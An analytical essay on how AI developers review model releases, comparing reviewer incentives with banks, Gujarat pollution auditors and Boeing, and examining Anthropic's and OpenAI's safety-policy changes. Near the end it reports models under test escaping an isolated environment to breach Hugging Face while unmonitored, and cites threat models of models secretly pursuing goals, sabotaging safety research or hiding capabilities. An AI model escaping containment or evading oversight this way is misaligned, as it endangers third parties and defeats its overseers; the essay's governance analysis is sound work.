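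Giving reasons for a decision works only if someone outside the decision reads them and can act on them. OpenAI admitted that its decision on GPT-4o was wrong but did not name who made it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military use of AI research, warns that people can end up recording that they considered a risk instead of changing the decision. It proposes a binding veto that applies only when a project crosses a preset threshold, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation.

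Their supporting model is less convincing than the warning. It assumes that responsibility weakens as more people share a decision. For $n$ people who each coordinate with probability $\alpha$, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^{\,n-1}}{n}.$$

This is about 0.13 with their default values of six people and $\alpha = 0.95$, and they set it to 1 when there is a veto. That assumes a veto always holds, but that is disputed. The directors who dismissed Altman had as much formal authority as anyone at OpenAI, and their decision lasted only days.

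Delaying a new model by a few days rarely matters much to anyone except a competitor, but delaying a repair can matter a lot. If an attacker finds a way round Kestrel's refusals and the engineers have a better version ready, a reviewer who blocks that version leaves the public with the vulnerable one. A developer would need an exception for urgent fixes and for withdrawals like the one in April 2025.

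The cost of a wrong refusal depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a release has a probability $p$ of causing \$200 billion in damage, which is within the range that OpenAI's framework calls severe. If a one-month hold costs everyone together \$200 million and would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{0.2}{200} = 0.1\%.$$

Refusing the model permanently, at a loss to the public of $20 billion in benefits, is justified only if $p$ is above 10%. Reviewers can seldom estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so they will often be wrong about permanent refusals. A mistaken one-month delay costs the public relatively little. For milder harms such as flattery, even a short delay must be much more likely to be right.

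A temporary block is therefore probably the better arrangement for severe risks. If Kestrel missed a published target, the review body could hold its release for 30 days, and only a recorded board vote could lift the hold sooner. The chief executive could argue for release but could not order it. To renew the hold after 30 days, the reviewers would have to present new evidence or show that a repair had failed, so they couldn't block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

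The power to block only releases that miss published targets would not have stopped GPT-4o's update, because nobody had set a target for sycophancy. The Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model that is within every threshold, and that power could have applied to the update. But it relies on the judgment of a few part-time directors, and outsiders have no published standard for judging whether they used it well.

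## Who reviewers answer to

A reviewer may know that Kestrel refuses only 84% of disguised hacking requests, below its 90% target, and have the right to block its release, but still has to decide to use that right. In the earlier example of the four steps to stopping a bad release, reviewers objected to 60% of the problems that reached them. If they objected to 90% and the other steps stayed the same, the share of bad releases stopped would rise from about 17% to 25%.

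### What an objection costs the reviewer

Reviewers' incentives matter more in borderline cases, because few reviewers would approve a model that misses its target by six percentage points. Suppose Kestrel refuses 89% of the requests in one test set and 91% in another, and the engineers argue that the second set is more realistic. A reviewer could say that Kestrel meets its target or that it falls short, and defend either conclusion without lying, so the decision can depend on which is more comfortable for the reviewer.

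How freely reviewers can object to a release depends a lot on their manager. If the manager also runs the team that built the model under review, an objection delays the project of the person who decides the reviewer's next pay rise. A bonus for launching by June also discourages objections. Even if nobody applies pressure, a reviewer who hopes to join the research team next year has a reason not to annoy it.

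Friendship between reviewers and engineers is harder to address with rules. A reviewer who has watched the engineers work weekends on Kestrel will probably find their explanation of a bad result more convincing than a stranger would. But a stranger is less likely to hear over lunch that one of the tests was broken.

Company shares push in both directions, because a disaster would hurt the share price too. However, shareholders can lose only what the company is worth. In the earlier example, a one-month hold that cost \$200 million was worthwhile for everyone together if the probability of a \$200 billion disaster was above 0.1%. Suppose that Kestrel's developer is worth \$50 billion and bears the whole cost of the hold. For its shareholders, the hold is worthwhile only if the probability is above

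$$\frac{0.2}{50} = 0.4\%.$$

If the probability is 0.2%, a reviewer who thinks like a shareholder would release a model that the public would want held.

### Chief risk officers at banks

Banks have had a similar problem for longer. A trader can earn large bonuses from a bet that makes a little money in most years and loses a huge amount in a rare bad one. Banks employ risk officers to prevent such bets, but the risk officers work for executives who also profit from those bets.

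Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks with stronger risk management lose less in bad times. They scored risk management at 72 large US bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, or its directors in charge of risk met often and had worked in banking. The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on the company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

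Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower tail risk in the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for permanent differences between companies. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. That is a large effect, but they used a slightly different sample and a different measure of tail risk in that paper.

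Cautious banks may choose both low risks and strong controls. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that did worst in 1998 had weaker controls than the others over the next eleven years and did not catch up. If banks learned from their losses, these banks should have strengthened their controls the most. The finding suggests that a bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both the risks it takes and its controls.

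Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed attitude to risk, but not the effect of a change in that attitude. For example, a new chief executive might cut risky trading and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain their whole result, though they called the two explanations very difficult to separate.

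The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test because it forced some banks to change. It required listed banks with at least \$10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least \$50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It used difference-in-differences to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above the size thresholds with those just below.

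Neither the committees nor the risk officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that the officers increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have wrongly suggested that the new officers caused the fall.

These results can be consistent, because the studies asked different questions. Ellul and Yerramilli used a broad definition of a chief risk officer, and by 2008 every company in their sample had one. Their scores reflected how much standing the officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether creating the post mattered. A bank can appoint an officer to satisfy the law and give them no power. It is also possible that Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how cautious banks were.

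There is a little evidence on reporting lines in particular. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, in which banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that performance was strongly associated with the practices boards use to set how much risk they will accept. Again, both results could arise because well-run banks choose good arrangements.

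The evidence from banks is a reason not to expect much from a new job title at an AI developer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a high score for describing an executive risk officer, but that score is weak evidence about risk unless the officer also has standing in the company.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewers' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could assign that independence at random. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit.

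Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings, even though they needed certificates, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

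The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
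- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

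Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so choosing more honest auditors doesn't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, changing the auditors' terms of work was enough to remove most of the false reports.

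About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Part of this difference comes from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the estimated difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, but many still exceeded the limits. A study that measured only compliance would have missed the main benefit. The same could happen at an AI developer if a stricter review made its worst models much safer but still left them short of their targets.

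The trial could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped by itself, but the researchers introduced it for all auditors in the new system at once and so had no comparison group. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business despite the repeat measurements.

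### Boeing employees who approved Boeing aircraft

Some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's own aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing pays them, so their position is closer to that of an AI developer's internal reviewers than that of Gujarat's auditors, who worked for separate firms.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated, and its 2020 findings drew on a survey that Boeing had run in 2016 among the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

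The committee also found that Boeing had an early warning about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the regulator.

Congress later ordered an expert review of how manufacturers use this delegated authority. The panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against reviewers through their salaries and the rankings used to decide who is furloughed.

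These inquiries are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The House committee was looking for the causes of a disaster and had no comparison group. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that the practice usually fails. The survey is more convincing because Boeing ran it two years before the first crash, when hindsight could not have influenced the answers. Still, it measured what employees perceived, and some may have described ordinary deadlines as undue pressure.

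### What transfers to AI developers

| | Banks | Gujarat's factories | Boeing | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reviewers | The bank | The plant, or a central fund under the new system | Boeing | The developer |
| What an outsider can measure | Share prices and bad loans | Pollution leaving the plant | Test results, incidents and crashes | Some test results, but hardly any rare harms |
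| Who can punish a bad result | Bank regulators | A state regulator that can close a plant | The FAA | Courts, and officials under a few new laws |

The biggest difference from pollution audits is that some AI safety targets can't be checked by measurement. An engineering college can measure a plant's waste water a few days after the auditor does and see whether the figures agree. A second team could also repeat Kestrel's refusal tests to check the 92%. But if the target is to "sufficiently minimize" a severe risk, as in OpenAI's framework, a second team can only add its own judgment of whether the developer met it.

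The regulator also mattered in Gujarat. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once, so plants had good reason to fear an accurate report. An honest report at an AI developer won't change a release unless an executive, the board or a government acts on it. California's fines of up to \$1 million per violation are small compared with the \$40 million that a month's delay would cost the company in the earlier example.

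Outsiders could check AI developers' test results for a cluster like the one just below Gujarat's pollution limits. If a developer set numerical targets and its models kept passing by one or two points, outsiders would have a reason to ask for repeat tests. The cluster would not prove dishonesty, because engineers might stop improving a safeguard once it reached the target. Duflo and colleagues considered a similar innocent explanation for the plants and used repeat measurements to reject it. Most developers' targets are too vague for this check to work now.

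The same auditors behaved differently under different terms, and this is the finding that transfers best to AI developers. It suggests that a developer should focus more on how it assigns, pays and checks reviewers than on finding unusually brave ones. A developer can't estimate the size of the effect from an experiment with factory auditors.

### Research and safety under one executive at OpenAI

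OpenAI seems to have moved its safety staff closer to its researchers in 2026. Chen (2026) wrote on 11 July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head of safety. The attack on Hugging Face began the same day, so the change was not a response to it.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that one executive can order researchers to fix a safety problem without negotiating with another department, and safety staff may hear about new models earlier. By the same logic, OpenAI's later training guidelines make research managers responsible for the safety of their own runs.

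The drawback is that someone with a stake in the research can decide a dispute between research and safety. Suppose the safety staff want six more weeks to test Kestrel and the researchers want to launch. If the departments have separate heads who disagree, they probably have to take it to the chief executive, who at least hears both sides. A shared head can settle the dispute privately, and the review body may then receive a proposal with no sign that anyone objected.

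OpenAI disputes a second reported change. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

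The two accounts agree that different senior people now cover different risks, but differ mainly on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. That could matter if a model is just below the threshold in two areas and the combination is more dangerous than either specialist realises. On OpenAI's account, Jain can form that overall view.

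It is less clear who can overrule Jain. OpenAI's reply shows that the company still had a head of safety in August, which fits Chen's report if Jain answers to the executive over research and safety. OpenAI didn't say whether she does. If she does, the veto over training runs that OpenAI proposed in September for its head of safety would be weaker than it looks, because she would be using it against her own manager's projects.

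No public evidence shows that the reorganisation changed a release decision. OpenAI put a hold on GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so the new structure evidently doesn't prevent holds. But that decision followed a serious breach, when executives had their own reasons to be careful. A borderline result in a year without such a breach, with a rival about to launch, would be a harder test of the reporting line.

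### A founder as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to founders of the company, first Sam McCandlish and then, in October 2024, Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer.

As a founder, Kaplan had more standing than almost anyone else the company could have chosen. He could disagree with the chief executive without worrying much about his career, and he understood the models well enough to notice a weak argument. If standing makes risk officers effective, as Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest, he was a good choice.

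Kaplan was also far from independent. As chief science officer, he had a professional interest in the models he reviewed, and founders normally have a large financial interest as well. He had worked closely for years with the people whose work he had to judge. None of this shows that he judged any model badly, and founders may care more than anyone about a company's stated mission.

Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off between the chance that they object and the chance that their objection holds. A junior reviewer with no shares may be quick to object to Kestrel but easy to overrule. A founder's objection would almost certainly hold, but the founder may be more reluctant to object. With invented chances of 0.9 for objecting and 0.3 for the objection holding, the junior reviewer stops 27% of the bad releases that reach review. A founder with a 0.4 chance of objecting and a 0.9 chance of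 the objection holding stops 36%, but would do worse than the junior reviewer if the founder's chance of objecting fell below 0.3.

A developer can leave the decision with a founder while also appointing someone else, with no stake in the launch, to check how the founder and the reviewers reach their conclusions. This is roughly the job of internal audit, the third of the three lines of defence.

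### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors would tell the board how far it can trust the people who decide whether to release Kestrel, but would not make that decision themselves. In Schuett's example, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit might tell it that the method for estimating them is flawed.

He argues that the people who evaluate a model are often the same people who built it, so their incentives may lead them to play down a worrying result without realising it. Auditors could sit in on staff discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also examine how the developer chooses its tests, since it can avoid a bad result by never testing for it.

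Schuett also wants auditors to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Pausing is extremely expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. They might complete every required document while barely considering whether to pause. To detect this, auditors could attend meetings and interview staff as well as read the documents.

The third benefit he describes is a safer place to report problems. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Sensitive details would also stay inside the company. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring could have used such a unit.

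Schuett acknowledges that auditors would annoy busy researchers, some of whom would fear having their mistakes exposed. Auditors could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, since a rushed launch can be expensive. Google's parent company, for example, lost \$100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

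A more serious problem is that senior managers can capture internal audit. It is formally independent, but executives often find informal ways to influence it. The work also depends on who does it, and Schuett doubts that many candidates know both auditing and AI. He suggests hiring people from each field and training them in the other. He thinks these problems are reasons to set up internal audit carefully, but that they do not outweigh its benefits.

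That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The Gujarat trial offers better support for one part of the job, repeating other people's measurements. But the trial combined repeat measurements with three other changes, and the people who repeated the measurements worked for separate institutions.

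A developer could copy several features of that trial. Its auditors could rerun a random fifth of the tests behind each release without telling the testers which ones. Alternatively, they could choose whole releases at random and check them thoroughly. If each release had a 20% chance of such a check, someone who distorted the results of ten releases would face at least one check with probability

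$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Auditors' pay should depend on accuracy, not on how many problems they find, because paying for problems would encourage false alarms. In Gujarat, the researchers could check an auditor's reading against a second measurement. An AI developer could check refusal rates and other test scores the same way. A fixed salary would be safer for judgments about rare disasters, since a good judgment would usually look the same as a lucky one.

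The Boeing panel's findings suggest that the board's safety committee should control that salary. Reporting directly to the board won't protect the audit unit for long if executives can freeze its head's pay or put the unit first in line for cuts. The committee should also appoint the head of audit, set the unit's budget and approve any dismissal. The head's pay should include no launch bonus and as few of the company's shares as possible. Because shares are a large part of what AI companies offer, the developer would lose some good candidates and need to offer more cash to attract others.

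Even a well-protected audit unit would depend on directors willing to act on its reports. It would work inside the company, so the directors would have reason to compare its findings with those of outside auditors.

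## Changing the target or acting outside the review

Suppose Kestrel's developer gives its testers plenty of time, lets its review body block releases and hires auditors who report to the board. Kestrel refuses 84% of disguised hacking requests, short of the 90% target. The developer could lower the target to 80% on Friday and release the model on Monday without overruling anyone. It could also call the launch a preview and decide that previews don't need a review. Either way, it would follow its own rules without making Kestrel any safer.

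### Honest and convenient changes

Developers sometimes need to loosen a target because they set it badly. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold for models' ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help, and required stricter safeguards for models that reached it. In October 2024 Anthropic made the threshold a checkpoint for more testing instead. It explained that it had set the threshold while still working out which abilities were dangerous, and no longer believed that models at that level needed the stricter safeguards. If that was right, keeping the old rule would have wasted effort.

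A developer that only wanted to launch on time could give a similar explanation, so outsiders need other signs. Four questions help:

- **Timing:** Did the developer change the target before it knew how its next model would score, or after the model had missed?
- **Direction:** Did the target become looser, and did anything else become stricter to make up for it?
- **Evidence:** What did the developer learn, and could anyone else check it?
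- **Approval:** Did somebody with no stake in the launch agree to the change?

Timing is the easiest of these to check. If a developer launches four models a year, a revision made at a random time has about a 15% chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch ($4 \times 14/365$). The chance that three randomly timed revisions all fall in those periods is about 0.4%. This pattern would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because developers often discover that a target makes no sense when they test a new model against it.

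A developer could avoid most of the suspicion by applying a looser target only to models it hasn't yet tested. Kestrel would still have to reach 90%, but its successor would only have to reach 80%. This would sometimes delay a safe model because the old target was too strict, so the board might need a way to grant exceptions publicly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The pledge also covered deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

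Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

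In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor that can't make such an argument, which is when Anthropic would have the most to lose by pausing.

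Anthropic justifies the change by saying that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

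This argument works only if a company that keeps developing models reduces the danger from others by more than it adds. Suppose rivals' models would carry a 6% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic paused, and Anthropic would add one percentage point by going ahead without adequate safeguards. The total would fall to 5% if Anthropic's safety research cut the risk from rivals' models by two points, but rise to 6.5% if it cut that risk by only half a point. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the company that has to estimate them also earns money by going ahead.

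Anthropic partly addresses that conflict of interest. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This check is stronger than the one on changes to the policy itself, which the board approves after only consulting the trust.

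The timing of the change doesn't look especially convenient for Anthropic. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and no public evidence shows that it changed the rule to save a particular model, although it gave partners access to Mythos Preview less than two months later. The case for the change is weaker. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen that they might not pause. It loosened its rule on pausing and in exchange gave the public regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

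The change also makes the company's other promises less reliable. A pledge to pause is useful mainly because it restrains a company when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected pausing to become expensive. It now says it will try not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

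### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it dropped its rule against releasing models above medium risk. It also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers (Fortune, 2025). It said it would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. A reviewer who thought a new model was dangerously persuasive could therefore no longer cite a target the model had missed.

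The framework also allows for looser requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

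The clause has a sensible rationale. If anyone can download a model that hacks into power stations, strict safeguards on Kestrel protect few people and mostly inconvenience its honest users. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor. If a rival released a model like Kestrel that refused only 40% of hacking requests, Kestrel's developer could cut its own target from 90% to 50% and still be more protective than the rival.

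The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because several companies could all meet it at once. If five developers each loosen their safeguards and each add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can reasonably call its own contribution negligible, but together they have added one percentage point.

OpenAI's clause is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's argument, because it depends on something a rival has already done and OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

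### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company explained that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face breach and to the finding that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities.

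OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by the end of November. On 1 September it still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical, and on 28 September it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases in training. The April 2025 text is therefore still the one to judge releases against.

OpenAI has good reason to rewrite its rules, because an unreleased model's attack on another company showed that the old ones left something out. The timing is more awkward, since OpenAI is revising its rules for Critical models just as it has its first one. This hardly matters if the new version keeps or strengthens the April 2025 rule on halting development at Critical, but letting development continue on easier terms would raise the question of whether Astra could have met the old ones.

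Delay also causes problems, because OpenAI's staff are working under rules that their leadership has called out of date. A manager who wants to skip a step can now argue that it will soon disappear anyway.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can get much the same result by interpreting its existing framework less strictly. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

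It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution. The safeguards that the framework requires for High include protections against misalignment during large-scale internal use. These are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

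The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying the model. It claimed that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB-53, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, OpenAI said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only if High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction.

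OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a policy. A model that can write an attack when asked, but loses track of its own plans after twenty minutes, is dangerous mainly when a human attacker uses it, so safeguards against the model acting on its own would add little.

There are three reasons to doubt that this was the right reading for this launch. First, OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. Second, the safeguards now depended on long-range autonomy, which is one of the Research Categories in OpenAI's framework and so had no threshold. Third, the same system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks", although long-range autonomy may well mean something more demanding.

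The third reason is that cyber ability is the only tracked risk that triggers safeguards against misalignment, as the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025. Adding a condition to that trigger narrows the protection a lot.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to set aside their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this subject, so it is likely to notice cases that support its argument. But OpenAI's own admission of ambiguity is enough to show a weakness in the review, because a review body can't reliably enforce a rule if the company decides what the rule means at launch.

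When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it. A developer could likewise apply the stricter reading of an ambiguous safety target to any model it has already built, then clarify the wording for later models. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to add the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or publicly explain the exception. Since OpenAI already treated the model as High without proof, it could have been equally cautious about autonomy.

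### Launches that avoided review

Sometimes a developer or its partner keeps the target but skips the review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve models such as GPT-4 before users got them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had.

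The test was a partial release because it gave members of the public in India access to the model, though the people who ran it may have seen it as an experiment and not a launch. If reviewers examine only what the company calls a launch, the product team can keep a release out of review by calling it something else.

By Murati's account, Altman wrongly claimed that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip safety review. The Wall Street Journal had reported this in 2025, adding that OpenAI's top lawyer was confused about how Altman had got that impression. It is unclear whether the model skipped the review in the end. Whoever grants an exemption should write to the review body directly, so that nobody has to rely on an executive's report of what a lawyer said. This would have helped whether Altman's claim was a lie or a misunderstanding.

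Labels such as "experimental" can also delay the publication of safety evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until the following month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. A missing report doesn't mean a model wasn't tested, and Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But outsiders could not check, even though hundreds of thousands of people can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

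Small updates pose a subtler problem. Suppose each update makes Kestrel 5% better at some dangerous task, and the developer reviews an update only if it is much more capable than the version before. No single update ever qualifies. After ten of them, Kestrel is

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times as good as the version that the review body last saw.

The solution is to compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Anthropic's 2024 rules did something like this by requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, even if each was small. Under version 3.0 of the rules, Anthropic compares a new public model with those in its latest Risk Report, which is at most six months old if the company keeps to schedule.

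### The breach that happened before any release decision

Two models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had not released one of the models to the public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

A release review mainly covers what customers could do with a model, and no customer was involved in this attack. Even an absolute veto over releases would not have helped the Safety Advisory Group prevent it unless the group also had influence over how OpenAI ran its tests.

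A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $a$ be the chance that a model causes a serious incident before release, $b$ the chance that it would do so afterwards if nobody reviewed the release, and $s$ the share of the later risk that the review removes. For small probabilities, the total is about

$$a + (1-s)\,b.$$

If $a$ is 2%, $b$ is 3% and the review removes 90% of the later risk, $b$, the total falls from 5% to 2.3%. Even a perfect review could not get it below 2%. As developers give models more freedom in training and internal use, $a$ grows, so more risk remains however good the release review is.

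OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have known that the models were good at hacking, which it was testing them for, and still have misjudged how far they would get. Bonta also said that this was one of 80 known incidents, but the figure is hard to interpret because it came without a definition of an incident.

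His lawsuit is about the testing, not a release. It relies on California's public nuisance and unfair business practices laws, which don't depend on whether OpenAI offered the models to the public.

The breach also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, the same ones that the Midas Project had found missing in February. These doubts don't show that stricter compliance in February would have prevented the attack in July, because the February dispute was about a different model and a cyber test might not count as "large-scale internal deployment". If it doesn't, the test fell under neither the rules for models that staff use widely nor the rules for models that the public can use.

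### Reviewing models in training and internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Apollo Research, had warned about this gap the year before. It argued that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that build them, and that there seemed to be no rules for using them there. A model in internal use may have fewer safeguards and more access than the public version. A company may also use it for especially sensitive work, such as building the next model.

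They concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could use its role in AI research to gain access and resources unnoticed. The second is that a model working as intended could give one company so much power, out of public view, that it threatens democratic institutions. A release review is poorly suited to catching either, because both can cause harm without a release.

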